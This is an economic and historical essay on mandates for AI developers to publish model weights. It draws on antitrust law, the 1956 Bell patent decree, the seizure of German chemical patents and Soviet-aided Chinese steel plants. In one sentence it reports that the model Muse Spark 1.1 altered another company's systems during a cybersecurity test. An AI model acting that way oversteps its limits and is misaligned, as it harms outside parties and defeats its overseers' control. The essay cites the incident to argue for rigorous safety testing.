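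How many laboratories accepted would depend on how much they need the protection. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former antitrust officials doubt laboratories need it at all. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". In a 2014 policy statement, the commission and the Justice Department said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats is unlikely to break antitrust law. A laboratory with a more ambitious plan can ask the Justice Department to review it in advance.

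The protection would be more valuable for cooperation that goes beyond warnings about attackers. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a joint slowdown could count as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, and that existing safe harbours only partly cover such agreements. Lawfare notes that OpenAI and Anthropic used models already on the market for their joint safety evaluation in 2025, possibly because they feared that work on unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention. A safe harbour limited to theft and distillation would leave out much of the cooperation for which laboratories most need legal cover.

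In the invented example, each month as the only seller is worth $0.7 billion to the developer. Publishing the full model after nine months would cost it $2.1 billion if no open rival would otherwise have appeared during the twelve months that the model sells. If a rival would have appeared after six months, but cooperation against distillation delayed it until the release, the developer would gain $2.1 billion by accepting. But a published model is also easier to distil, which is one reason laboratories keep even their old models closed. The developer could limit its losses by publishing a weaker version, but Gupta and colleagues want models good enough to win users from Chinese ones. They admit that only a narrow range of models would be strong enough, safe enough and harmless enough to the developer's business.

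A laboratory that declined would also benefit if others accepted, since it could download their models and keep its own private. If the leading developer declined for this reason, the scheme would produce regular releases from the developers behind it, which have the most reason to publish anyway.

The risk evaluation adds further uncertainty because a serious evaluation will sometimes block publication, most often of the most capable models. Tech Policy Press argues that Meta should test Muse Spark 1.2, whose weights it plans to publish, as rigorously as its closed predecessor, Muse Spark 1.1, which altered another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Congress would have to decide whether a developer whose models keep failing the evaluation can keep its antitrust protection. If it can, the developer with the most dangerous models might be protected without publishing anything.

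### How a developer responds to a standard of openness

Some laws already reward openness. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts open-source models from certain documentation duties, provided that nobody charges for them. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) analyze how a developer would respond to such a rule in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*. A regulator sets a standard θ for openness, on a scale from 0 (fully closed) to 1 (fully open). A developer that falls short pays a penalty p, which may be a fine or the cost of the duties from which open models are exempt. A specialist company can then adapt the developer's model and share the revenue with the developer.

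A more open model costs the developer more to document and release, and it brings in less revenue from users. In return the developer gains some reputation and saves on hosting. It prefers to keep the model closed and pay if

p < θ(δα₁ + α₀ − εα₁ − cα₁).

Here α₀ is the model's original performance and α₁ is its performance after the specialist improves it. δ is the developer's share of the revenue, ε is the reputation the developer gains from openness, and c is the cost of hosting. Revenue equals α₁.

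Suppose the model's performance is 1 and the specialist adds nothing. Suppose also that the developer would keep all the revenue from a closed model, hosting costs 0.01, and reputation is worth 0.15. The developer's payoff is then 0.99 − p if it stays closed and 0.99 − 1.84θ if it just meets the standard.

| Standard (θ) | Penalty (p) | Payoff if closed | Payoff if it complies | Developer's choice |
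|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.53 | Stays closed and pays |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.53 | Complies |
| 0.75 | 1.2 | −0.21 | −0.39 | Withdraws the model |

The better a model performs, the larger the penalty needed for compliance, because a better model earns more while it is closed. A fine that persuades the developer of a mediocre model to open it may be a minor expense for the leader. Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend penalties that depend on the model. They also find that a moderate standard can benefit both companies when the original model is weak, because the specialist's improvements add more revenue than the developer gives up. With a strong model, the standard can at best transfer money from the developer to the specialist.

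The same formula describes the safe-harbour trade if p stands for the value of the antitrust protection that a developer forgoes by declining. But a developer that declines is no worse off than it is now, so a badly chosen condition cannot drive an AI model off the market as a badly chosen fine can. If the formal model is right, a modest fine would be enough for the analog mandate, since a small copy costs the developer little. The formal model cannot predict how fast the frontier will advance because it takes the original AI model's performance as given, and it leaves out competing developers and the date of release.

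### The useful length of a delay

If a rule let developers delay publishing the full model, the delay would have to be long enough for the developer to recover its costs, or the next model might not get built. It would also have to be shorter than the time open rivals need to catch up, or the public would receive something it already has. In the invented example, the developer breaks even after 5.4 months as the only seller.

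The measured lag of open models is about the same length or shorter. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate of four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks, down from six to ten in 2025. If the arrival of an open rival reduces the developer's margin just as publication would, the example gives these results.

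| Months until an open rival catches up | Profit with no order ($ billion) | Delays that meet both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.0 | None |
| 6 | 0.4 | 5.4 to 6 months |
| 7 | 1.1 | 5.4 to 7 months |

With a lag of four months, no delay is both long enough to protect the developer and short enough to widen access. With a lag of seven months, the public could get the model at most 1.6 months earlier than an equivalent from someone else. Investors usually want more than their money back, which narrows the range further, since a 10% return on the training cost would require a delay of 6.1 months.

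The four-month row also shows that the example can't be quite right, because it has developers losing money even without an order, yet real developers keep spending. Either they recover their costs faster or customers go on paying for a closed model after an open one has matched its scores. Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), favours the first explanation. He says laboratories have only a few months after release to recover their costs before competition reduces their margins. A small change in the figures would alter the result. If the model cost $4 billion instead of $5 billion, the developer would break even at four months, and a delay of five or six months would meet both conditions whenever the lag was seven months.

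The lag would not stay fixed. Once leaders had to publish after five or six months, followers could start from the published model, which might shorten the next lag. An average lag also hides differences between tasks. Open models may match a closed one at writing software months before they match it at chemistry, so a late release could still add a skill that open models lack.

Safety is a separate reason to delay release. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* observes that people understand a model's risks better once it is behind the frontier, while a frontier model may pose unfamiliar ones. Developers could also give defenders early access during the delay. The delay of one to three months in the analog proposal is for this purpose, not for recovering costs.

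Congress could avoid setting a fixed delay by requiring publication as soon as a comparable open model appears. Publication would then add little to what the developer had already lost to competition, but it would hardly widen access. It would mainly benefit users who want an American model instead of a Chinese one, which the Manhattan Institute would consider a sufficient reason for the requirement.

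## The Bell System's patents, 1956

Predictions about Gold's law and the milder proposals rest on theory and invented figures, but the effects of forced sharing have been measured for older technologies. In 1956 an order ending an American antitrust case required the Bell System, the group of companies that ran most of the country's telephones, to license thousands of patents free of charge. Economists have since estimated how much invention followed.

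### The suit and the settlement

American Telephone & Telegraph (AT&T) headed the Bell System, whose operating companies controlled 98% of American facilities for long-distance calls and 85% of those for local calls. They bought their equipment from Western Electric, an AT&T subsidiary that made more than 90% of the country's telephone equipment. Western Electric used research from Bell Laboratories, whose scientists invented the transistor and the solar cell.

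The government sued Bell in January 1949, accusing it of shutting out rival manufacturers by signing exclusive contracts and refusing to license patents (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, 2017). The government wanted AT&T to give up Western Electric, which would be split into three competing companies. It also wanted AT&T to buy equipment by competitive bidding and license its patents at reasonable royalties.

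The government treated Bell leniently. The Defense Department relied on Bell Laboratories for military research, so it supported a pause in the case during the Korean War and later argued against a breakup. The attorney general asked Bell to suggest concessions "with no real injury" to itself, and in 1954 Bell offered to license its patents. Early that year, as the two sides discussed a settlement, AT&T's shares outperformed those of the other companies in the Dow Jones index by around 11%. Investors seem to have thought that keeping Western Electric was worth much more to AT&T than exclusive control of its patents.

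The case ended on 24 January 1956 with a consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides had accepted. Bell had to license every patent issued before that date, without royalties, to any applicant except General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already exchanged patents with Bell. The decree covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired US patents. Bell could charge reasonable royalties for later patents, and according to *Compulsory Licensing* (Gilbert 2019), licensees had to offer their own relevant patents on similar terms. The decree also barred Bell from every business except telecommunications.

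But Bell kept Western Electric, and Bell's operating companies could continue to buy only from Western Electric. Three years later, a House of Representatives committee called the decree "devoid of merit."

An inventor must describe an invention publicly to patent it, and a licence adds permission to use it. Bell's licensees still had to build the inventions themselves, while recipients of a model's weights would have a working product but less of an explanation.

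### Counting the inventions that followed

Watzinger and colleagues counted patent citations because there is no direct record of which inventions build on others. A new patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, and this requirement still applied to Bell's patents after they became free to use. Patent examiners also add some citations, which makes the measure noisier.

To estimate what would have happened without the decree, the economists compared each Bell patent with other owners' patents that were published in the same year, belonged to the same technology class and had the same number of citations in the five years before 1949. The main analysis used only Bell patents published before the lawsuit, in case the suit changed what Bell chose to patent. Of these 4,731 patents, 4,533 had at least one match, for a total of 70,180 comparison patents.

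From 1949 to 1954, other companies cited the two groups about equally often. In 1955 they began to cite Bell's patents more, and the gap lasted until about 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired. The rise probably began a year before the decree because Bell had already offered the licences, and the *New York Times* reported on the negotiations in May 1955.

Without the decree, every thousand Bell patents would have received about 115 citations a year from other companies between 1955 and 1960. They received about 135, or 17% more. That figure comes from the 2017 working paper. The abstract of the journal version, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), gives no percentage but reports the same pattern of a lasting increase only outside telecommunications. Three of the four economists later repeated the analysis without the transistor patents, and their figures again work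 out to an increase of about 17%.

Four companies gained nothing from the decree. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse could not get the free licences, and International Telephone and Telegraph already pooled patents with Bell. Together they made 12% of all citations to Bell's patents. If Bell's fields had simply become more popular, these four should have cited Bell more often too, but they did not.

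Young and small inventors accounted for about 70% of the increase. Watzinger and colleagues define this group as companies and individuals that had fewer than ten patents before 1949 and whose first patent was less than ten years old when they cited Bell. Citations from this group rose by 32%, while citations from everyone else rose by 6%, which is within the margin of error.

Bell's earlier licensing policy helps explain the difference. Bell had charged between 1% and 6% of the sales price, with lower rates for companies that offered their own patents in exchange. A company with hundreds of patents could negotiate a lower rate, but a newcomer had little to trade. The equivalent in AI would be a start-up that has no hope of negotiating for a frontier laboratory's weights.

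The total effect was modest. If it was the same for all 7,820 patents, the decree produced about 940 extra citations in six years. Watzinger and colleagues value the resulting patents at up to $5.7 billion, but this assumes that nobody would have made any of these inventions without the free licences. The effects in similar studies they review range from none for gene patents to a 50% increase after courts struck patents down.

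They also found a larger and longer-lasting effect when they counted all new patents, whether or not those patents cited Bell. In narrow fields where Bell had to license a patent, other companies filed about 25% more patents over the first five years than in comparable fields, and the difference kept growing after Bell's patents expired. This evidence is weaker because the difference began to appear in 1953, before Bell offered the free licences. Some of the difference may come from the general growth of electronics, or from Bell's 1952 decision to license the transistor.

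### Why telephone equipment did not improve

The government had brought the case to open the market for telephone equipment, and about 42% of the licensed patents were most likely to be used there. Yet almost all the extra citations came from patents unrelated to telecommunications. The industries that gained included audio equipment, measuring instruments and motor vehicles.

A company that used Bell's patents to design a better telephone had hardly anyone to sell it to. Bell's operating companies were by far the largest buyers of telephone equipment, and they bought from Western Electric. They also refused to connect any telephone that Western Electric had not made, so a competitor could not sell to households either. One witness told Congress that permission to manufacture was "rather a useless thing" without a market. Outside telecommunications, Bell owned patents but sold no competing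 products, and the decree prevented it from entering those markets.

Watzinger and colleagues found no sign of decline in Bell's own telecommunications patents, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that telephone technology ran out of good ideas in the 1950s. They conclude that compulsory licensing does not restore innovation when a dominant company can still keep competitors away from customers, and that those cases call for structural remedies, such as separating the manufacturer from the telephone network. This conclusion assumes that, without that barrier, free patents would have been about as useful to telephone makers as to other industries.

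The government eventually tried the structural remedy. It sued again in 1974, and Bell was broken into separate companies in 1984. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, found that telecommunications patenting by American inventors then rose by 19%, and that companies unrelated to Bell accounted for the increase. The two remedies came 28 years apart, and the technology changed greatly in between, so the comparison is suggestive at best. A breakup can also be very expensive, and ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023) recommends one only where cheaper measures cannot bring the same benefits.

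Xerox also dominated its market, but licensing still seems to have helped there. A 1975 settlement required Xerox to license its plain-paper copier patents, some for free and the rest for at most 1.5% of the licensee's sales. According to Gilbert, new competitors then introduced automatic document feeders and a small "convenience copier" for a market Xerox had ignored. Gilbert calls this an anecdote, but it fits the explanation for Bell, since households could not plug another company's telephone into Bell's network. Xerox had no similar way to stop offices from using another company's copier.

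The market for hosted AI models currently looks more like the copier market than the telephone market, because the developer of a published model cannot stop other hosts from reaching customers. But some developers also own the phones, office software or search engines through which people use AI. If such a developer blocked other models from those products, a release order would give competitors its technology but no way to reach the people who use them.

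### The transistor and Bell's teaching

Bell had begun to share the transistor, its most important invention, before the decree. Transistors switch and amplify electric current, and replaced vacuum tubes, which were bulky and often burned out. In 1952 Bell offered standard licences to its transistor patents for an advance of $25,000, which counted towards future royalties. The offer was voluntary, but the antitrust case was still pending and managers did not want to draw attention to Bell's market power by charging high prices. Some of Bell's engineers also expected to learn from other companies' improvements.

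Bell taught its licensees how to use the technology. In April 1952 more than 100 people from almost 40 companies attended a nine-day symposium, where Bell's staff explained how transistors worked and how to manufacture them. Much of this know-how was not in the patents. Bell also published the material in two books, which engineers nicknamed "Ma Bell's cookbook". Bell trained Jack Kilby, who later co-invented the integrated circuit. Sony, then a struggling young company, licensed the patents and built a pocket radio that sold more than 1.5 million units.

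*Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) applies the same matching method to 72 transistor patents. After the 1952 symposium, other companies' citations to them rose by about 135% relative to the comparison patents, eight times the effect of the 1956 decree on Bell's other patents. Many of the extra citations came from outside the transistor's own field, whereas the decree's effect on Bell's other patents stayed mostly within each patent's field. AI also has uses in many industries, so the transistor may be the better guide to how far the effects of a release order would spread.

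The teaching seems to have helped. Companies that attended a symposium increased their citations by about 610%, compared with 99% for everyone else. They made a third of the extra citations but only 7% of the citations to the comparison patents. However, the companies that sent engineers to a nine-day course were probably already the most interested in transistors. Companies that neither attended nor held one of the first licences still roughly doubled their citations, and accounted for 60% of the total increase. Nagler and colleagues conclude that both the licences and the teaching mattered, but that many inventors managed with only the patents and the books.

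Technical assistance may also have mattered under the 1956 decree. Foreign companies could use Bell's patents free of charge but did not receive technical assistance, and the decree had a smaller effect on their citations.

Bell wanted to please the government and hoped to benefit from other companies' discoveries, so it had reasons to teach well. An AI developer that published its weights under protest would have little reason to explain them. Gilbert warns that licensing may fail to promote competition unless the owner also transfers know-how, and that the parties can argue for years about how much help is enough.

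The availability of licences to any company on known terms mattered more than the size of the royalty. Bell charged 5% of a transistor's selling price in 1950 and 2% from 1953, and the decree removed the charge on existing patents in 1956. Citations did not rise further when the licences became free. This is an argument for a compulsory licence with a fee over free publication, since the fee might preserve some of the developer's income without greatly reducing the spread of the technology. But the fee would have to be much larger than Bell's to make up the $3.8 billion loss in the earlier example of same-day release. A 5% royalty would do so only if licensees' sales reached $76 billion.

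The main weakness of the transistor study is that its comparison patents may be poor matches, because few inventions resemble the transistor. Nagler and colleagues therefore also compared how often different industries cited the same transistor patents. Citations rose strongly outside telecommunications, but not inside it, where Bell still controlled the market. The study cannot show whether licensing led to more inventions or only to earlier ones, but earlier inventions are enough to make the frontier advance faster.

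### Bell's own research afterwards

Bell kept inventing after the decree. For every thousand Bell patents, Bell itself made about 6 fewer citations a year to them, and other companies made about 20 more. Bell filed slightly fewer patents than it would have if it had kept its earlier share of each field. Bell Laboratories grew from 10,000 staff in 1955 to 12,000 in 1960 and 15,000 in 1965. But Bell's research became narrower, with a larger share of its patents in telecommunications, the only business the decree left open to it.

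Watzinger and colleagues attribute this mild response mostly to rate-of-return regulation, which lets a monopoly charge prices that cover its costs plus a permitted profit on its capital. Telephone subscribers could therefore keep paying for Bell's research even if nobody paid for its patents. Bell also had fairly little to lose from the licences. A federal investigation in 1934 had found that it used fewer than half of the patents it owned or controlled, and after 1956 it could still charge royalties on new patents.

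An AI developer that depends on investors is in a much weaker position than Bell was, because nobody guarantees it a return on a training run. Bell's licensees mostly worked in industries where Bell sold nothing, but recipients of a developer's weights could compete for its customers. Gold's law would also cover every future model on sale, whereas the decree made only existing patents free. Watzinger and colleagues point out that these features of the decree probably kept it from discouraging Bell from inventing. Their 17% estimate therefore measures what other inventors gain from access, with almost nothing subtracted for inventions the owner would otherwise have made.

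A company that pays for AI research out of advertising or cloud computing is somewhat closer to Bell, because a release order would not affect its main income. An order that covered only models already on sale would also be closer to the decree, if developers believed the government would not issue another.

Regulation is probably not the whole explanation for Bell's behaviour, because other companies have also kept inventing after compulsory licensing. Gilbert describes a study by Colleen Chien of six merger settlements, which found no significant fall in the patent owners' patenting in five of them. An earlier study by F. M. Scherer found that companies under antitrust licensing orders filed fewer patents but did not cut their research spending. However, these orders covered particular companies, and other inventors had little reason to expect the same treatment. Gilbert supports compulsory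 licensing as an occasional remedy but would strongly oppose its widespread use, because that would weaken the incentive to invent.

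## German chemical patents in the United States after 1917

During the First World War, the US government seized the American patents of German chemical companies, and licences went to companies that wanted to replace the German firms. The German firms therefore had more to lose than the Bell System, whose licences mostly helped industries it did not serve. Economists have measured how much American inventors gained and whether German inventors gave up inventing.

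### From licence to seizure

Before the war, German companies dominated the production of synthetic dyes and drugs. *Compulsory Licensing: Evidence from the Trading with the Enemy Act* (Moser and Voena, 2012) reports that they received 70% of US patents for synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910. A British blockade then cut off supplies, and the last shipment of German dyes reached the United States in March 1915. The price of indigo rose from 20 cents a pound in 1914 to nearly 70 cents in 1917.

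Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in October 1917, six months after declaring war on Germany. At first the act allowed the president to grant American companies compulsory licences to use enemy-owned patents in return for royalties, which the Treasury held in trust for the owners. The chemical company Du Pont got a licence for three German patents in January 1918 and paid about $62,000.

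Congress soon made the terms harsher. In March 1918 it let the Alien Property Custodian, the official in charge of enemy property, sell that property as if he owned it. In November, a week before the armistice, it authorised the seizure of enemy-owned patents. The Saturday Evening Post's *The Colors of War* (2026) describes how agents of the Custodian, A. Mitchell Palmer, took over Bayer's factory in Rensselaer, New York, and the patents for all its products. Palmer justified the seizures on national security grounds, since the industry that made dyes could also make explosives and poison gas.

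In 1919 the government sold the chemical patents for $271,850 to the Chemical Foundation, a company created under Palmer's direction to license them to American companies on equal terms. People in the chemical industry bought its shares. Its unpaid president, Francis Garvan, was also the Custodian who sold it the patents. The government later sued to cancel the sale, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in *United States v. Chemical Foundation, Inc.* (1926) and ruled that Congress could take enemy property without compensating the owners. In *Farbwerke v. Chemical Foundation* (1931), the Court ruled that the seizure had also taken the owners' right to royalties from Du Pont's earlier use.

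### Patents by American inventors

Moser and Voena studied 128,953 US patents from 1875 to 1939 in 19 broad classes of chemicals, which the Patent Office divides into 7,248 narrow subclasses. The Chemical Foundation licensed 727 of the seized patents, in 336 of those subclasses. The economists calculated how much annual patenting by American inventors changed after 1918 in the subclasses with licensed patents, then subtracted the change in the others. This removes the effect of anything that helped all of American chemistry equally, such as better universities.

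American inventors obtained about 0.15 more patents a year in each subclass with a licence, an increase of about 25% over the postwar average of 0.62 a year per subclass. Other versions of the calculation give 16% to 40%, and Moser and Voena summarise the effect as about 20%.

The Patent Office files many patents under several subclasses, and the main analysis counts them in each. When Moser and Voena counted each patent only in its main subclass, the increase fell to 8%, which is within the margin of error. Subclasses with more licences still had significantly larger increases.

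American companies mostly licensed patents in fields where they were weak, which makes it less likely that they were choosing fields that were about to grow anyway. Americans had produced 85% of earlier patents across all the subclasses where seized patents were available, but only 50% in those where companies took licences. When Moser and Voena repeated the analysis with the number of patents available for licensing, whether or not anyone licensed them, each available patent still raised American patenting by about 9%.

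Tariffs are harder to rule out. Steen's *Creating a Synthetic Organic Chemicals Industry in the United States, 1914-1930* attributes the growth of the industry to both protection from imports and confiscation. Tariffs covered the whole industry, but they probably helped most where German competition had been strongest, which is also where American companies took most of their licences. French inventors did not patent more in the licensed subclasses after the war, which suggests that the wartime absence of German competitors was not enough to cause the increase. But American tariffs did not protect French companies, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of tariffs.

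The evidence from indigo is more useful here because all indigo producers had the same tariff protection and wartime shortage. American inventors patented more in the indigo subclasses with licences. Each licence was associated with 0.027 more patents a year, compared with an average of only 0.04. Licensing therefore seems to have had a separate effect, although its exact size is uncertain.

### Years of learning

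Other companies responded to Bell's free licences almost at once, but the American chemical industry took much longer. The Chemical Foundation granted most of its licences between 1919 and 1922. The increase first became clear in patents granted in 1927. The full effect appeared only in the early 1930s, and after 1932 the increase was above 40%. Since the Patent Office took two or three years to grant a patent, inventors began filing the applications behind the full effect in large numbers around 1928 or 1929, six to nine years after most of the licences.

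The delay seems to have happened mainly because the patents did not contain enough information to make the products. By late 1919, American companies could make only about a hundred more dyes than before the war. Du Pont's first batches of indigo came out green. The German company BASF's patents on the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen in the air, described the equipment, temperatures and pressures in detail. But they left out details of the catalyst, the substance that makes the reaction fast enough to be useful, and American companies needed nearly a decade to replicate the process.

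The Winthrop Chemical Company acquired Bayer's factory and machinery as well as its patents, but could not work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell. The authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors, and nobody else knew how to run the machines.

Soon after the war, Du Pont sought the know-how missing from the patents by hiring four dye experts who had worked for Bayer in Germany. *Germans Call for Arrest of Chemists Who Fled to America*, a newspaper report from Cologne, describes how the German authorities issued warrants for all four, accusing them of betraying trade secrets. Dutch officials had seized a trunk of documents and drawings on its way out of Germany. One of the chemists denied bringing any papers and said that his contract with Bayer had expired. In *German Dye Tricks Baffle Americans*, Du Pont explained that many of the patent records were incomplete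 or misleading and that "only a German chemist" could put them to practical use. Du Pont had an interest in saying this because it was defending itself against an accusation of theft, but the troubles at Winthrop and elsewhere support its explanation.

Some of the know-how was already in the United States. German companies had long employed skilled staff at their American import businesses, and Steen found in *Confiscated commerce* that many of these people joined the new domestic industry when the war ruined the import trade.

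Practice in making the chemicals also mattered. Moser and Voena found that each licence Du Pont held raised Du Pont's patenting in that subclass about four times as much as a licence held by another company did. One would expect this if people learn chemistry by making chemicals, although Du Pont may have chosen licences that suited its existing research. Many of the licensed patents had probably expired by the early 1930s, since American patents lasted 17 years and German inventors obtained few during the war. The skills were still useful after the permission to use the patents was worth little.

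Some of the delay came from the recession of 1920 rather than from learning. During the recession, Du Pont cut its dye research staff from 565 to 217 in about six months.

The German patents were already public before the seizure, whereas a release order would disclose a secret. Recipients of a model's weights could also run it with far less trouble than Du Pont had with indigo. But learning to train a better model could still take years, and companies in a hurry would probably hire people who know how, as Du Pont did.

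### German companies after the seizure

Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2017) found in *Compulsory licensing and innovation* that German chemical companies whose patents Americans licensed produced about 30% more inventions afterwards. If losing control of patents discouraged inventors, these companies should have invented less in the fields where Americans received licences.

*Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, a working paper by Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2015), covers 79,591 patents that the German Patent Office granted between 1900 and 1930 in 212 fields of chemistry. It counts 1,246 licensed American patents, many more than the 727 in the earlier study. In the 101 fields with licensed patents, German inventors applied for an average of 10.8 patents per field per year before 1919 and 16.5 afterwards. In the other fields, the average rose only from 5.1 to 5.5. After adjusting for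 patenting by foreigners in each field, which should reflect changes in demand and science, the economists estimated that licensing was associated with a 28% increase in patenting by German inventors.

A company can also file many trivial patents to obstruct its competitors. German inventors had to pay rising annual fees to keep a patent, so they usually renewed only those they considered valuable. The increase was 17% among patents renewed for at least five years, so some of the 28% increase probably consisted of less valuable patents.

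The estimates for individual companies vary more. Fifty German companies had patents that Americans licensed, and Bayer and BASF owned most of those patents. Compared with other German companies, these fifty increased their patenting in the affected fields by 91%. But the largest companies merged into IG Farben in the mid-1920s, and the economists had to guess how to divide its later patents among them. Using only data up to 1924, the increase was 35%, which is closer to the published estimate.

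There are reasons to doubt that the licences caused the increase. Patenting in the affected fields may already have been growing slightly faster before 1919, though adjusting for this made the estimated effect larger. In azo dyes, the field with the most licences, German patenting fell from 28.8 to 24.2 a year. Baten and colleagues attribute this to the collapse of wartime demand, which left dye makers with too much capacity. Many of the new patents also came from German companies that had never patented in these fields. An American licence gave these companies no rights in Germany, so they may have entered because the fields had become more attractive for other reasons.

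The companies could also afford research because their real profits had risen by 44% between 1913 and 1917, partly from sales of war chemicals, and because the seizure did not affect their patents in Germany. By contrast, an AI developer whose weights became public would lose exclusive control of them in every country at once.

### Why competition can increase research

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a company with no competitors has a weak reason to improve its product, because much of the income from the new version replaces income from the old one. Once competitors can sell the old version, the company has little income left to replace, and a better product lets it escape the competition.

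Suppose, with invented figures, that a German company earns $10 million a year from a blue dye and could develop a better one for $3 million a year. As the only seller, it would earn $12 million from the better dye, and the extra $2 million would not cover the research. If American companies can make the old dye, the German company earns only $1 million from it but could earn $6 million from the better one, so the research is worthwhile.

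| Dyes that competitors may make | Income without the better dye ($ million) | Income with it ($ million) | Gain before research costs ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Only the old dye | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Every dye, old or new | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The argument has limits even when the company keeps its new dye to itself. Joseph Schumpeter argued that large companies with secure profits are better able to pay for research. Philippe Aghion and colleagues later combined the two views, arguing that some competition encourages research where there was little competition before, but that more competition in a crowded market mostly reduces the reward for research. Baten and colleagues report that the increase in German patenting came mainly from fields in which a few companies had held most of the patents. This fits the theory, but the estimates for fields grouped by concentration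 are imprecise, and the estimate for the most concentrated fields is negative.

### A single seizure and a standing rule

The seizure of thousands of patents put German companies in the second row of the table. They lost their old American patents but could expect to keep new ones, and they acted as if they did. In the 19 classes that Moser and Voena studied, German inventors received 259 US patents in 1911, only 32 in 1919, and 353 in 1930. If they had thought the United States would soon confiscate patents again, they would have had less reason to pay for new ones.

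A law like Gold's would put AI developers in the third row, where a company cannot escape competition by building something better. The German evidence therefore gives no reason to think that such a law would increase frontier research, and the competition argument implies that the law would reduce it.

Baten and colleagues similarly think that compulsory licensing in general can promote innovation only if governments can credibly promise to reserve it for exceptional emergencies. This promise is hard to keep because, once an invention exists, a government can always benefit the public by making it free. Companies know this and may invest less in new inventions.

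The war made it easier to believe that the seizure would not be repeated. Congress took the patents because their owners were enemies, and that reason ended with the war. If a government ordered developers to publish AI models because they were too profitable or too important to leave in private hands, the same reason would apply to the next generation of models. Developers might believe that the order would not be repeated if the government tied it to a particular event, such as a war or a company's conviction for breaking antitrust law.

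Even then, the promise would be hard to keep because AI models become outdated quickly. A seized dye patent could remain useful for a decade or more, but open models now catch up with closed ones within months. A government that wanted to keep access wide would soon have to order another release.

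## Soviet factories in China and mRNA vaccines

It is hard to say how much of the delay in American dye-making came from missing know-how. The effect of know-how is easier to measure in a Chinese steel programme of the 1950s, because some factories received foreign machines along with teachers, while others received similar machines without teachers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a small South African company tried to copy a vaccine whose makers refused to teach the company how to produce it.

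### Steel plants with and without teachers

In February 1950 China and the Soviet Union signed a treaty of alliance, and the Soviet Union then helped build large industrial clusters known as the 156 Projects, although only 139 went ahead. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) values the projects at $80 billion in 2020 prices, or about 46% of China's national income in 1949. Steel received the largest share of the money.

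Each steel plant was supposed to copy a specific Soviet plant. It would receive modern machinery and blueprints, and Soviet experts would spend about three years there. They would teach engineers mathematics, chemistry and production planning, teach supervisors quality control, and train technicians to operate the machines.

Almost everything arrived late. Fires and railway accidents destroyed equipment, Soviet factories could not keep up with the orders, and translators took longer than expected to learn Chinese. The new plants started work with old Chinese equipment while they waited. In July 1960, as the alliance broke down, the Soviet Union withdrew its experts and stopped its deliveries. Of the 304 steel plants, 98 had received equipment and training, 91 had received only equipment, and 115 had received neither.

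How much a plant gained from Soviet help depended a lot on luck. Plants at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were all meant to be copies of the same blast furnace plant in Volgograd. The furnaces for Baotou and Tangshan left the Soviet Union in 1957, but a fire destroyed the one for Taiyuan. The instructors reached China in 1958, trained the workers at Baotou, and had to go home before they got to Tangshan. The steel specialist Gardner Clark visited in the early 1960s and found Baotou making high-quality steel. At Tangshan, workers copied Soviet designs "without thinking" and scrapped an enormous amount of what they made. Taiyuan was still using its outdated equipment.

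Giorcelli and Li followed all 304 plants for 40 years and compared how output changed in the three groups. Before the transfers, the groups had similar output, quality and staff, and their output had followed the same trend for five years. The government did not later give any group more raw materials or loans than the others.

Equipment alone had no clear effect on output for the first two years, probably because workers struggled to operate it. Output then rose, and seven years after the transfer it was 12.0% higher than in plants that had received nothing. The advantage shrank after that, and by year 20 it was too small to distinguish from zero.

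Training had a larger effect. After two years, plants with both equipment and training produced 7.9% more than plants with only equipment. The gap grew to 19.1% after 20 years and 48.7% after 40, though the plants with training did not use more workers, coke or iron.

Some of the gain came from better work habits. Soviet experts introduced a sampling routine that cut the time needed to test molten metal from 50 minutes to two, so workers could correct a batch before it was ruined. But the gain lasted mainly because the trained plants could replace the Soviet machines, which were obsolete by the late 1960s. Trained plants developed a new steelmaking process that blew oxygen through molten iron, and many adopted furnaces that cast steel continuously. Plants that had received only equipment were no more likely to do either than plants that had received nothing.

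The know-how also spread to other plants. The clusters included 684 plants that were not eligible for Soviet help. Those that bought from or sold to trained plants became about 19% more productive than those linked to plants that had received only equipment. Trained plants ran courses for the staff of related plants, which may explain the difference.

The study measures how much training adds when a factory already has the equipment. It cannot isolate the effect of training because no plant received training without equipment. The plants without training were also unusually isolated, because the Soviet experts had taken their materials home and a Western embargo lasted until at least 1978. Tangshan could not hire people with the know-how, as Du Pont had. In a more open economy, the untrained plants might have caught up, so the 48.7% probably overstates the value of know-how to an AI company.

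### Permission to use vaccine patents

In October 2020 India and South Africa proposed that members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) suspend many of their obligations to protect intellectual property for the duration of the pandemic. The WTO adopted a much narrower decision in June 2022. Medicines Law & Policy's *WTO Covid-19 TRIPS Decision* comments that it was no longer the kind of waiver its sponsors had proposed.

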